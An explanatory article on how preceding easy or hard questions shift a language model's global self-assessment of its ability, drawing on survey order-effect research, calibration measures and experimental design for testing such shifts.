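# How Preceding Questions Change an AI System's Assessment of Itself

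## What a global self-assessment is, and why earlier questions can change it

A global self-assessment is a single overall judgment that an AI system gives of its own ability or reliability, either in general or across a whole domain. The judgment can depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Suppose a user starts a new conversation by asking a language model, "What percentage of university-level statistics problems do you solve correctly?" The model answers 80%. In another new conversation, the user first sets five easy problems, such as finding the probability of two heads in a row, then asks the same question in the same words, and the model answers 88%. When five hard problems on the limiting behaviour of estimators come first, it answers 65%. These numbers are invented for an example that will be used throughout.

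The 80% is the model's baseline rating, the global self-assessment it gives in a fresh conversation. The easy and hard problems are targeted probes, which are specific questions or tasks the user gives the system before the global question. An order effect is a difference in an answer caused by what the user asked before it. In the example, the rating rises after easy probes and falls after hard ones. Survey researchers call this movement towards the probes assimilation, and movement away from them contrast. The model itself is the same in each conversation and would solve the same share of university-level statistics problems in a fair test, so if the question means the same thing each time, at most one of the three answers can be right.

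### What goes into the answer

A language model generates text a small piece at a time. It computes each piece from parameters fixed during training and from the text currently in its context, which is the conversation and instructions it receives as input. An ordinary model has no record of its past successes from which it could look up a percentage.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its documentation that every user message and every response accumulates in the context during a conversation. When the model in the example reaches the global question after five hard problems, its input therefore includes the problems and its own five attempts, with any hesitations and mistakes they contain. Those attempts can affect its answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found in 22 models that switching a model's earlier answer between yes and no shifted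 its answer to a different question.

A new conversation normally removes all this text, so it can supply a baseline. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", so earlier messages count only if the developer sends them again. But Anthropic describes a memory feature in which Claude writes notes in one conversation and the application adds them at the start of the next. If memory is switched on, a tester who sets hard problems on Monday may not get a baseline from a new conversation on Tuesday.

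With no probes in the context, the 80% has to come largely from training, which has given models general beliefs about AI systems, such as that they handle textbook mathematics well or that they make things up. There is evidence that models' self-assessments depend heavily on such beliefs. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve particular items from six benchmarks. They concluded that the models' answers reflect what language models as a class can do but little about each model's specific abilities; one model's self-assessments described another model's performance about as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a similar conclusion about models' predictions of their own behaviour. If these findings carry over to global ratings, the baseline in the example is closer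 to an estimate for a typical AI assistant than to a report on this one, and a few concrete problems could easily change it.

### One answer, one task, a whole domain

Researchers ask models about their own reliability at several levels, and results at one level do not necessarily hold at another. Confidence in one answer is the model's estimate, after solving a problem, of how likely its solution is to be right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a prediction for one task as an estimate of expected performance on a given question before the model answers it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call these two levels after-the-fact and in-advance confidence.

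A global self-assessment is a judgment about a whole class of problems, such as "university-level statistics problems", rather than a particular one. The class is large and loosely defined, so the model has to rely on its own idea of what belongs to it and how hard a typical problem is. A global self-assessment also differs from the answer to "How many of those five did you get right?", which is a retrospective estimate over a short list that someone can mark.

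A prediction can be hard to distinguish from confidence in an answer, because a model that reasons at length before replying may solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then report confidence in the solution. Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero on single-step coding tasks to prevent this. When Moran and Whiting asked reasoning models about their confidence on mathematics problems, the models responded by attempting the problems. A model can't do this with the global question, which contains no problem to attempt.

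The choice of noun also matters. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their confidence, ability and effort, among other things, after each task. For most models, effort or ability ratings separated correct from incorrect responses better than confidence ratings did. The researchers always asked for confidence last so that it wouldn't influence the other ratings. This was a sensible precaution, although in a separate check the results held up whether the models gave one rating at a time or all of them together.

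### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. For example, a person or model that reports 75% confidence over a set of trials is optimally calibrated when 75% of the answers are correct (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*).

Ten statistics problems are enough to show how this works. Suppose the model states 90% confidence in six of its answers and 60% in the other four. Five of the six turn out to be correct, and one of the four. The success rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, while the mean stated confidence is (6 × 90% + 4 × 60%) / 10 = 78%. Overconfidence is the difference:

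overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share correct = 78% − 60% = 18 percentage points.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula in a preregistered study of 11 models. Mean confidence was 88%, but 79% of answers were correct, so the models were overconfident by 9 points on average.

Discrimination is a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes the problems the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pairing each of the six correct answers here with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1. With half a point for a tie, the score is (15 + 4) / 24 = 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

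The table keeps the same ten results and varies only the confidence that the model states.

| Stated confidence | Mean | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on six problems, 60% on four | 78% | 18 points | 0.79 |
| 72% on six problems, 42% on four | 60% | 0 points | 0.79 |
| 60% on all ten | 60% | 0 points | 0.50 |

Taking 18 points off every figure cures the overconfidence and leaves discrimination where it was. A flat 60% is also right on average, yet it gives a user no help in deciding which answers to check. Nor does a zero average gap guarantee good calibration throughout. In the middle row the model is correct on 83% of the answers to which it gives 72%, and on only 25% of those to which it gives 42%. For this reason researchers often report the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, takes the size of the gap within each group and averages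 the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. In the middle row it comes to about 14 points. (Moran and Whiting use "calibration" for what is here discrimination.)

Being good at a task does not make a model well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

A single global percentage can be too high or too low, but only ratings of several domains can show whether a model distinguishes its stronger domains from its weaker ones. The closest real counterpart to the statistics question is in *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 18 models, with no conversation history, to estimate their accuracy in each of 20 subjects from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, including econometrics. Averaged over subjects, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its accuracy by 25 points and GPT-5.5 underestimated its accuracy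 by about 6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 93% of the questions correctly but rated itself 68 points too low.

That last result is even stranger given that the same model's confidence in its individual answers had an expected calibration error of under 5 points. GPT-5.4 showed the reverse pattern, with subject estimates that were within a point of the truth on average but a calibration error of 13 points for its confidence in single answers. Researchers therefore have to test a model's global self-assessments directly, because they cannot infer how good these are from confidence scores on single questions.

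### Why the rating moves

One explanation for the 65% after hard problems is that the probes gave the model evidence about its performance. This evidence is clearest when the answers are marked. Barkan and colleagues offered models a sequence of coding tasks and left earlier submissions and their outcomes in the context. Some models lowered their estimates of success in response, and others hardly did. Even an unmarked attempt may contain signs of failure, such as a derivation that ends in a negative variance, and that attempt is still in the model's input.

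Ungraded attempts are still poor evidence, because models tend to judge them generously. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an experiment with four-option questions. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the totals ran from about 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when it appeared as the user's. Difficulty also distorts confidence. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. On the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, mean confidence was 34%, while the actual probability of success was about 10%. A model that treated its own confidence on five hard probes as accurate would therefore learn too little from them.

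The rating may also fall because of priming, meaning that the hard problems made some considerations more available without adding evidence about how often the model succeeds. Five questions about estimators bring difficult proofs and subtle conditions into the context, and perhaps also the common view that AI systems make mathematical mistakes. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numeric self-reports, provides the closest experimental support. It used internal readouts, which are estimates of a model's state computed from its activations. Asking a model to rate a concept shifted the readout of that concept, in every model and for every concept studied. The questions were about things like affect, length and formality, so applying the result to ratings of ability is an analogy.

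Finally, the probes may change how the model interprets the global question. After five easy problems, it may take "university-level statistics" to mean first-year exercises, and after five hard ones, doctoral exam questions. It might even take the question to be about the five problems it has just attempted. In these cases, 88% and 65% could both be correct answers to different questions. Yin and colleagues worded their prompts to separate two of these readings. Without a history, they asked for expected accuracy, and with a history, they asked what fraction of the answers in that session had been right.

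DeepSeek-V4-Pro's odd result suggests that how a model interprets the question can matter a lot, even with no probes. Its average estimate is about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The prompt opened by stipulating that there was no interaction history or task outcome to go on, and the model may have estimated how someone who knows nothing would score. This is conjecture, but it fits the number better than any plausible view of the model's ability does.

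Of these routes, only evidence can make the rating more accurate for a good reason. Suppose the model's true success rate is 70%. Its rating after hard problems, 65%, is then closer to the truth than its baseline of 80%. If the hard problems merely made failure more salient, the rating improved by luck, because the model happened to be overconfident. The same five problems would also have lowered the rating of a model that solves 95%, and made that rating less accurate. The content of evidence, by contrast, depends on the ability being rated. A model that solves 95% of such problems would usually do better on the same five than one that solves 70%, so its rating would have reason to move differently.

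The evidence still needs the right weight. Five problems are a small sample, and the user picked them because they were hard. If the model already expected to solve two of five problems this hard, and it solves two, its rating should stay at 80%. A change that the evidence from the probes does justify is called a warranted update.

Availability can improve a rating when a probe brings up a weakness that the baseline rating overlooked. The improvement comes from the weakness itself, which is evidence about ability. Availability only affects which facts get attention, and that depends on the topics the user happened to choose. Five questions on the model's best topic would have drawn attention away from the same weakness. Probes can also help by making a vague question precise, which makes it easier to answer well. But the answer then covers a narrower set of problems, so the gap between it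 and the baseline measures a difference between two questions. A user who wants to know about doctoral-level problems does better to write "doctoral-level" into the question.

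## How specific questions change general judgments in people

Şahin (2021), in *Effect of Item Order on Certain Psychometric Properties*, traces research on question order back to the 1940s. Much of it compares people's answers to a general question when it comes before or after a specific question on the same subject. Survey researchers call this a part-whole sequence. Satisfaction with a relationship is part of satisfaction with life, much as five problems about estimators are part of university-level statistics. (The poll questions about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore, a famous case of order effects, are different because neither question includes the other.)

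The effect can go in either direction, and Meier and Song (2025) review examples of both in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*. One survey experiment found a contrast effect, in which support for legal abortion in general was lower after a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. In one study of marriage, people reported less general happiness after rating their marriages, which most of them rated highly. In another, happily married people reported more general happiness after the same kind of question. A theory of part-whole sequences therefore has to explain when each effect occurs.

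### The conversational model

*Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (Schwarz, Strack and Mai, 1991) is the best-known attempt to explain how specific questions change people's general judgments. Part of its explanation is about memory and part is about conversation.

When people answer a survey question about their life as a whole, they use what comes to mind rather than reviewing everything they remember. If they have just rated their relationship, thoughts about it are easy to recall, so it gets more weight in the general answer than it otherwise would. This moves the general answer toward the relationship rating, an effect called assimilation.

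The conversational explanation is about how people interpret the general question. Speakers normally avoid asking for information they have just received. If a colleague asks about your injured knee and then asks how you are, you will probably talk about something other than the knee. Similarly, a respondent who has just described a relationship may understand "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole?" as a question about everything else and leave the relationship out, which produces contrast.

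According to the model, this norm against repetition applies only when the two questions seem to belong to the same conversation. When survey questions seem unconnected, as they often do, respondents have no reason to leave anything out, and assimilation follows. A shared introduction ("We would now like to ask about two aspects of your life") connects the questions and should produce contrast.

When several specific questions come first, the model instead predicts assimilation, even if all the questions clearly belong together. After questions about work, leisure and a relationship, a general question sounds like a request to sum up, so the respondent includes the specific answers in the general one.

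In an invented example, two people each rate their work, health and leisure at 6 out of 10. One rates their relationship at 3 and the other at 9. Each person's overall rating is a weighted average of the four areas, and the weight on the relationship varies from case to case.

| Weight on the relationship | Person with a 3 | Person with a 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other areas | 5.25 | 6.75 | 1.5 |
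| Double | 4.8 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| None | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The mean of the two overall ratings is 6 in every row, so a researcher who looked only at means would see no order effect. But the link between relationship satisfaction and life satisfaction changes, so Schwarz and his colleagues compared correlations. A correlation of 0 means the two answers have no linear relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect positive linear relationship.

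In the basic comparison, 100 participants answered both questions in random order. The correlation between their answers was 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when the relationship question came first. The model predicts this assimilation for unconnected questions. When a shared introduction connected the two questions, the correlation fell to 0.18. With three specific questions, however, the shared introduction did not remove the link between relationship satisfaction and life satisfaction. The results fitted the model well, but each group was small.

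### The replication

Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 published experiments, ran the basic comparison again with 7,460 participants. The correlation was 0.44 when the general question came first and 0.38 when the specific question came first, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result.

The original estimate was always imprecise. To compare two correlations, researchers usually convert each one with Fisher's transformation and subtract:

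z(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

q = z(0.67) − z(0.32) = 0.81 − 0.33 = 0.48.

With 50 people in each order, the standard error of q is √(1/47 + 1/47), or about 0.21. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.07 to 0.88, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

| Sample | Participants | Specific first | General first | q (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 100 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.48 (0.07 to 0.88) |
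| Many Labs 2, everyone | 7,460 | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.02) |
| Many Labs 2, these questions at the start | 470 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) |

The last row shows that the relationship question had no effect even among the 470 people who answered these questions before anything else. This matters because most participants in the replication had already completed other tasks, which might have weakened the effect. About 3% of the separate samples showed a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction and about 5% in the opposite direction, which is not far from what chance would produce.

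Other evidence also suggests that the early results were too large. In a 1988 experiment by Strack, Martin and Schwarz, which Şahin summarises, the correlation between happiness with dating and general happiness was 0.16 when the general question came first and 0.55 when the dating question came first. On his blog Replication Index, Ulrich Schimmack describes the findings of Strack and Schwarz as clear outliers among studies of item order. He also cites a 2005 meta-analysis he wrote with Oishi, in which earlier questions had only a small effect on judgments of well-being and the pattern varied between studies. These criticisms are not independent, since Schimmack is behind both, but the replication supports them.

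Many Labs 2 repeated only the comparison between the two orders for a single specific question, without the shared introduction or the three specific questions, so it tested only part of the model. The claim that one specific question strongly pulls the general answer towards it now looks weak, at least for life satisfaction. The replication did not test whether several specific questions have a more dependable effect.

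### Several specific questions before a general one

Meier and Song tested this with 1,352 American adults, who each rated the risk of either tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or poor air quality. The general question was how risky the hazard was. The 13 specific questions covered how severe the consequences would be, how worried the person felt, how likely the hazard was in their community, and how likely it was to harm them if it occurred. Participants answered every question on a five-point scale, and the researchers randomised whether the general question came first or last.

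The mean general rating was 4.08 when it came first and 3.74 when it came last. Among people who gave the specific answers first, the mean of those answers was 3.05, so the general rating moved about a third of the way towards them. The general rating also became more closely related to the specific answers. A one-point difference in the specific answers went with a difference of 0.61 points in the general rating when the general rating came first, and 0.72 points when it came last. The change in the means is much stronger evidence than the change in the relationship, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

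This is the assimilation that the 1991 model predicts after several specific questions. But the experiment always asked all 13 questions, so it cannot show that the number mattered. Thinking about particular features of a hazard may have been enough to produce the effect. Meier and Song suggest that people might call tornadoes very risky because they picture devastating winds, and then lower the rating after considering how rarely tornadoes occur where they live. If so, the later rating might be better, because it accounts for something relevant that people had overlooked.

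The specific answers were about the same whether the general question came first (3.11) or last (3.05). This may be because a question about local tornadoes leaves less room for interpretation than one about risk in general. Specific answers can still influence one another. Ratings of severity and worry averaged 3.29 when those questions came before the ones about probability and 2.98 when they came after, while the probability ratings stayed the same in both orders.

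The order of specific questions can affect even a total computed from the answers. Şahin gave 430 students a 30-item questionnaire about using the internet during lectures for purposes unrelated to class. One group saw the items sorted by topic, and the other saw the same items mixed together. The mean total was 69.2 for the sorted version and 74.5 for the mixed one, a small difference (0.2 standard deviations).

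Meier and Song found a larger order effect among people who enjoy analytical thinking, although they had expected these people to resist order effects. After the specific questions, general ratings fell by 0.47 points for people one standard deviation above the mean on this trait and by 0.22 points for those one standard deviation below. This would fit the idea that careful respondents actively use their earlier answers, but the evidence is weak. Meier and Song tested four personal characteristics against four order effects, and one significant result in 16 tests can easily occur by chance.

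### Failing a quiz and then rating one's interest

People can get knowledge questions wrong, unlike questions about happiness and risk, which have no correct answers. This makes knowledge questions more like the problems in the statistics example. Political surveys have often placed them before a self-rating.

Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber (1984) asked Americans how much they followed government and public affairs. Some respondents had just faced difficult questions about the record of their own representative in Congress. After failing to answer these, people were much less likely to say that they followed public affairs "most of the time" than people who rated their interest first. The researchers' title describes the likely reasoning: *What Must My Interest in Politics Be If I Just Told You "I Don't Know"?*

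The same researchers found that self-ratings rose after questions that made people look interested, whereas hard questions had lowered them, as in the statistics example. Respondents more often called themselves "very interested" in political campaigns if they had just answered several questions about the 1980 presidential campaign in ways that implied they were following it.

One explanation is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they would infer someone else's. On this account, people who fail to recall anything about a representative may take the failure as evidence that they have little interest in politics, in addition to being reminded of the subject.

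Failing a question about politics is stronger evidence that someone does not follow politics closely when the question is easy. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people follow politics closely, and that 54 of these 60 and 39 of the other 40 fail a very hard question. Of the 93 people who fail, 58% follow politics closely, which is almost the same as the 60% in the whole group, so failing should barely change anyone's self-rating. If 6 of the 60 and 24 of the other 40 fail an easy question, only 20% of those who fail follow politics closely, so failing is a good reason to reconsider one's self-rating. In this example, someone who sharply lowers their rating after failing the hard question has overreacted, probably because they do not realise that almost everyone fails it.

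If people rate themselves lower because they are looking for the cause of their failure, another explanation for it should make the drop smaller. *Question-Order Effects in Surveys* (Lasorsa, 2003) tested this with three versions of a survey. People who were asked difficult political questions before rating themselves reported less interest in politics and less attention to the news. The drop was smaller when an item between the quiz and the self-ratings offered an excuse for poor knowledge. Survey researchers call such an item a buffer.

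A second experiment, which Lasorsa published in 2009, makes another explanation less convincing, that a buffer works simply by putting distance between the questions. The buffer questions asked how well politicians and the media keep people informed. When they came after the quiz, the drop in reported interest was again smaller, but when they came before it, the drop was larger than with no buffer questions. Distance cannot explain the larger drop. Perhaps people who had just said that the media kept them well informed found it harder to excuse their ignorance, but this is only a guess. Lasorsa concluded that priming can explain context effects in general but has trouble explaining specific ones.

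Schwarz and Schuman had already connected buffer questions to this search for causes in *Politics knowledge, attribution, and inferred interests in politics* (1997). Psychologists use "attribution" to mean deciding what caused an event. A buffer that affects attribution is different from neutral filler, which is unrelated questions of similar length and format. If the buffer questions happen to suggest an excuse, a smaller order effect does not show that the original effect fades with distance.

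Knowledge questions can also change what people think a self-rating is about. *Measuring scientific interest* describes an experiment in which 2,099 people rated their interest in science after answering one of four sets of questions, which were either easy or difficult and covered either physical or life science. The earlier questions influenced the ratings, and the researchers compared two explanations. People might try to make their interest match their earlier answers (consistency), or the questions might affect how they understand the subject (framing). The results fitted framing better. A person who has just answered questions about the human body may have a different idea of "science" from someone who has answered questions about electrons.

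### Trying to explain, and counting correct answers

People might conclude from a failed attempt that they have little interest in a subject, or that they understand it less than they thought. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote detailed explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil call people's initial overestimate of their understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

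They argue that people mistake a familiar picture of a device for knowledge of how its parts interact. Someone can imagine a key turning in a lock without knowing what the pins do, and the gap only becomes obvious when they have to write down each step. The drop was much smaller, or absent, for other kinds of knowledge, such as the names of capital cities or the plots of films. People can easily check whether they know a country's capital, because they either recall the name or don't.

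This drop looks more justified than the drop in political interest does, because the task tests exactly what the rating describes and participants see how much of the explanation is missing. The result is also narrower, because people rated the same devices they had tried to explain. It does not establish whether someone who fails to explain a lock should lower their rating of their general mechanical knowledge, or by how much.

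A person's overall judgment of a set of answers can also differ from their judgments of the individual answers. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave people two-choice general-knowledge questions. Participants stated their confidence in each answer and, after every 50 questions, estimated how many they had got right. On a typical set of general-knowledge questions, mean confidence was well above the share of correct answers, but the estimated totals were close to the actual totals. For example, a person's confidence ratings might average 75%, which implies 37 or 38 correct answers out of 50, but the same person might estimate that they got 30 right.

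Estimated totals are not always more accurate than confidence ratings. The researchers also asked people which of two randomly sampled German cities was larger. People's confidence in individual answers was about right, but they underestimated how many they had answered correctly. In both cases, the estimated total was lower than the confidence ratings implied.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that this happens because people use different information for the two judgments. To decide which of two cities is larger, a person might use the fact that only one has a team in the top football league, and base their confidence on how often that clue gives the right answer. To estimate how many answers they got right, the same person thinks about how well they usually do on tests of this kind, so the total is not a sum of the confidence ratings. If people do summarise after several specific questions,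 their summary need not be an average of those answers. In Meier and Song's experiment, too, the general risk rating stayed well above the mean of the specific ones.

### What the theories predict for a model's self-rating

A language model might show the pattern of answers that each of these theories predicts, but for different reasons, or it might not show the pattern at all. It might follow the norm against repetition because many conversations in its training text do, even if it has none of the difficulty people have in recalling information. Researchers have rerun the 1991 study on GPT-3.5, but a model's ratings of its own ability need a separate test.

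The conversational model can predict either a lower or a higher rating after a single probe. Suppose the AI system in the statistics example treats the subject as four equal topics, with expected success rates of 95%, 85%, 80% and 60%. Its baseline rating is the average, 80%. A user then sets a problem from the weakest topic. If this topic now gets double weight, the rating falls to 76%. If the system takes the global question to be about the other three topics, the rating rises to about 87%. These figures assume that the problem brings a whole topic to mind. Leaving out one problem from a subject with thousands would barely change the rating.

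The problem and the global question normally appear in the same conversation, where the 1991 model predicts contrast. If the AI system fails the problem, self-perception theory predicts the opposite. The system's rating should fall, and fall further if the problem seemed easy. Given the replication's results, an effect close to zero would also be unsurprising. A tester can at least make clear what the rating should include by asking about "university-level statistics, including the topic of the last problem".

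After many probes, the theories agree more closely. The global question should sound like a request to sum up, so the rating should move towards the model's performance on the probes, or towards its impression of that performance. The rating could stay close to 80% if the user has covered all four topics evenly, but would move towards 60% if every problem comes from the weakest topic. However, the 1991 study used specific questions about different areas of life, and the theory does not settle whether five problems on one topic would count as several questions that call for a summary or as one subject that the model has already dealt with.

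The study of explanations suggests that the effect will also depend on what the probes ask the model to do. Asking "Do you understand how this estimator behaves in large samples?" may leave the self-rating unchanged, while asking for the full derivation may lower it. The findings on confidence suggest that the model's estimate of how many of the five problems it solved may differ from its average confidence in the solutions.

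Lasorsa's buffer items suggest a way to test why a rating falls after hard problems. Before asking the global question, the tester could tell the model that the problems came from research papers and that most statisticians would fail them. If the rating fell because the model treated its failures as evidence about its ability at university level, this information should raise the rating again. If it fell because the problems made difficult statistics more prominent in the context, another sentence about their difficulty should not raise the rating and might lower it further.

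## How the shift is measured and separated from a justified update

In the statistics example, the ratings of 80%, 88% and 65% each came from a single conversation. That is too few to show that the probes had an effect, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same model might answer 80% in one new conversation and 72% in the next. A tester therefore has to run many conversations of each kind and compare the average ratings. To decide whether the shift is justified, the tester must also calculate how far the rating should have moved.

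### Setting up the experiment

The tester assigns every new conversation at random to one of four groups, which experimenters call arms:

- In the baseline arm, the global question comes first.
- In the neutral filler arm, it follows five unrelated requests of similar length, such as summarising short passages about canals.
- In the easy-probe arm, it follows five easy statistics problems.
- In the hard-probe arm, it follows five hard ones.

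Memory between conversations has to be off, and all arms of the experiment should run at the same time. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeatedly asking models to recommend brands, warns that systematic changes in a model over time can look like random noise. If the baseline conversations ran in March and the hard-probe conversations in April, an update to the model could be mistaken for an order effect.

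Two differences between averages summarise the results:

shift = mean rating after probes − mean baseline rating

difficulty contrast = mean rating after hard probes − mean rating after easy probes

Suppose that the averages match the ratings in the example and that the filler arm comes out at 78%.

| Arm | Mean rating | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | – |
| Neutral filler | 78% | −2 points |
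| Easy probes | 88% | +8 points |
| Hard probes | 65% | −15 points |

The difficulty contrast is 65 − 88 = −23 points. Both probe arms contain five statistics problems, so neither the subject nor the length of the conversation can easily explain the contrast. The tester also needs a baseline, because the contrast would be the same if the easy probes had raised the rating by 23 points and the hard ones had not changed it. The filler arm suggests that a longer conversation alone lowers the rating by 2 points, so the content of the hard probes would account for 13 of the 15 points lost from baseline.

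The tester measures the model's true accuracy separately. They collect a pool of problems that represents university-level statistics, draw a few hundred at random, give the model each one in its own conversation and mark the answers. If the model solves 280 out of 400, its accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the uncertainty in such a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. Repeating the same 400 problems reduces only the second part, so adding new problems is more useful.

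The accuracy test also helps with choosing probes. A problem that people find hard may be easy for a model, so "hard" should mean that this model often fails problems of that kind. Repeating a small version of the test after the probes is also useful, because five worked problems in the context might make the model better or worse at statistics, in which case a change in the rating would be justified.

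Software for giving questionnaires to models already supports much of this design. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht et al., 2025) describes a tool that can present each question in a new conversation, one at a time in a single conversation, or all together in one message. The single message would be a poor choice here because the model would receive the global question before answering the probes.

Kreutner and colleagues had 10 models play the part of 7,530 American survey respondents and rate their feelings towards various social groups from 0 to 100. For nine of the models, the spread of answers within groups of respondents was closer to that of real people when the earlier questions stayed in the conversation. The improvement was about 9 points for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, and half a point for Llama-3.3-70B. The ratings were of the respondents' feelings, so they are weak evidence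 of how far a model's rating of itself would move.

### How many conversations, and how many wordings

The number of conversations depends on how much the ratings vary and how small a shift the tester wants to detect. Suppose that ratings within an arm have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, and that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

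n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 5² ≈ 63 conversations per arm.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take four times as many conversations, about 250 per arm. The conversations have to be independent, so three ratings from the same conversation don't count as three separate observations.

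Sending exactly the same words 63 times would measure the shift precisely for that wording, but the shift might be different with another. "What percentage of university-level statistics problems do you solve correctly?" and "Out of 100 university-level statistics problems, how many would you get right?" mean the same thing, but hard probes might lower one answer by 12 points and the other by 4.

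There is good evidence that rewording a question changes models' answers more than repeating it does. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

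A model can give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated but a different one when the prompt is reworded, so a tester who only repeats the prompt can miss the uncertainty in its answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models questions from international surveys of values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical answers in all ten repetitions of each question, as expected at deterministic settings. But when they tried 30 versions of the accompanying instructions, its answers to a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

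Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula that divides each source of variation by the number of times the experiment samples it. Adapted to the shift, with the same wordings in both arms and only two sources of variation, it becomes

variance of the estimated shift = τ²/V + 2σ²/n,

where V is the number of wordings, τ is the SD of the true shift from one wording to another, σ is the SD of ratings among conversations with the same wording, and n is the number of conversations per arm. The table takes τ to be 4 points and σ to be 10.

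| Wordings | Conversations per arm | Standard error of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 630 | 4.0 points |
| 9 | 63 | 2.2 points |
| 63 | 63 | 1.9 points |

Spreading the same number of conversations across nine wordings halves the standard error, while running ten times as many with one wording barely reduces it. Detecting a 5-point shift with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. With nine wordings, this takes about 142 conversations per arm instead of 63, and with five or fewer, no number of conversations is enough. The probes should vary too. If every conversation in the hard-probe arm uses the same five problems, the result may be specific to those problems, so the tester should draw new ones from a pool each time.

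The value of τ is a guess, and wording does not always matter this much. In one of Messing's applications, in which models judged whether other models' responses were safe, the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge accounted for about 44%. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the main sources of variation before spending the rest of the budget. Each prompt still needs to be repeated, even when a study uses several wordings. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and 34% of the variance in creative outputs to differences between answers from the same model to the same prompt.

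### The order of the answer options

Many questionnaires offer a list of answers, such as five ranges from "0–20%" to "81–100%", rather than asking for a percentage. The model may then favour an option because of its place in the list, which is a different effect from the influence of earlier questions.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested this on nine models with 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They reversed the list of answers, moving the first option to the end, and asked each version 25 times. All nine models chose that option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was only 5% for one model, but Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than 20 times as often. People show a similar tendency when they hear the options read aloud. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues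 (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys and mostly found a preference for the later option.

Reversing the order of the answer options can change the result by as much as the shift the tester is trying to measure. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that it changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suspected that the small size of their model, Phi-3-mini, contributed to the effect.

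A preference for the last option cancels out of the shift if it is equally strong in every arm. It causes trouble when the list differs between arms, or when the probes change how strongly the model prefers the last option. The remedy is to reverse the list in half of the conversations in each arm and report both halves. In this invented example, the model leans towards whichever end of the scale comes last:

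| Order of the options | Mean baseline rating | Mean rating after hard probes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 84% | 69% | −15 points |
| High to low | 76% | 61% | −15 points |

The order of the options changes the ratings by 8 points, and the probes change them by 15. If the tester had used the low-to-high list for the baseline and the high-to-low list after the probes, the shift would have looked like −23 points. Swapping the lists would have made it look like −7. QSTN lets a tester reverse or randomise the order of the questions and the order of the options independently.

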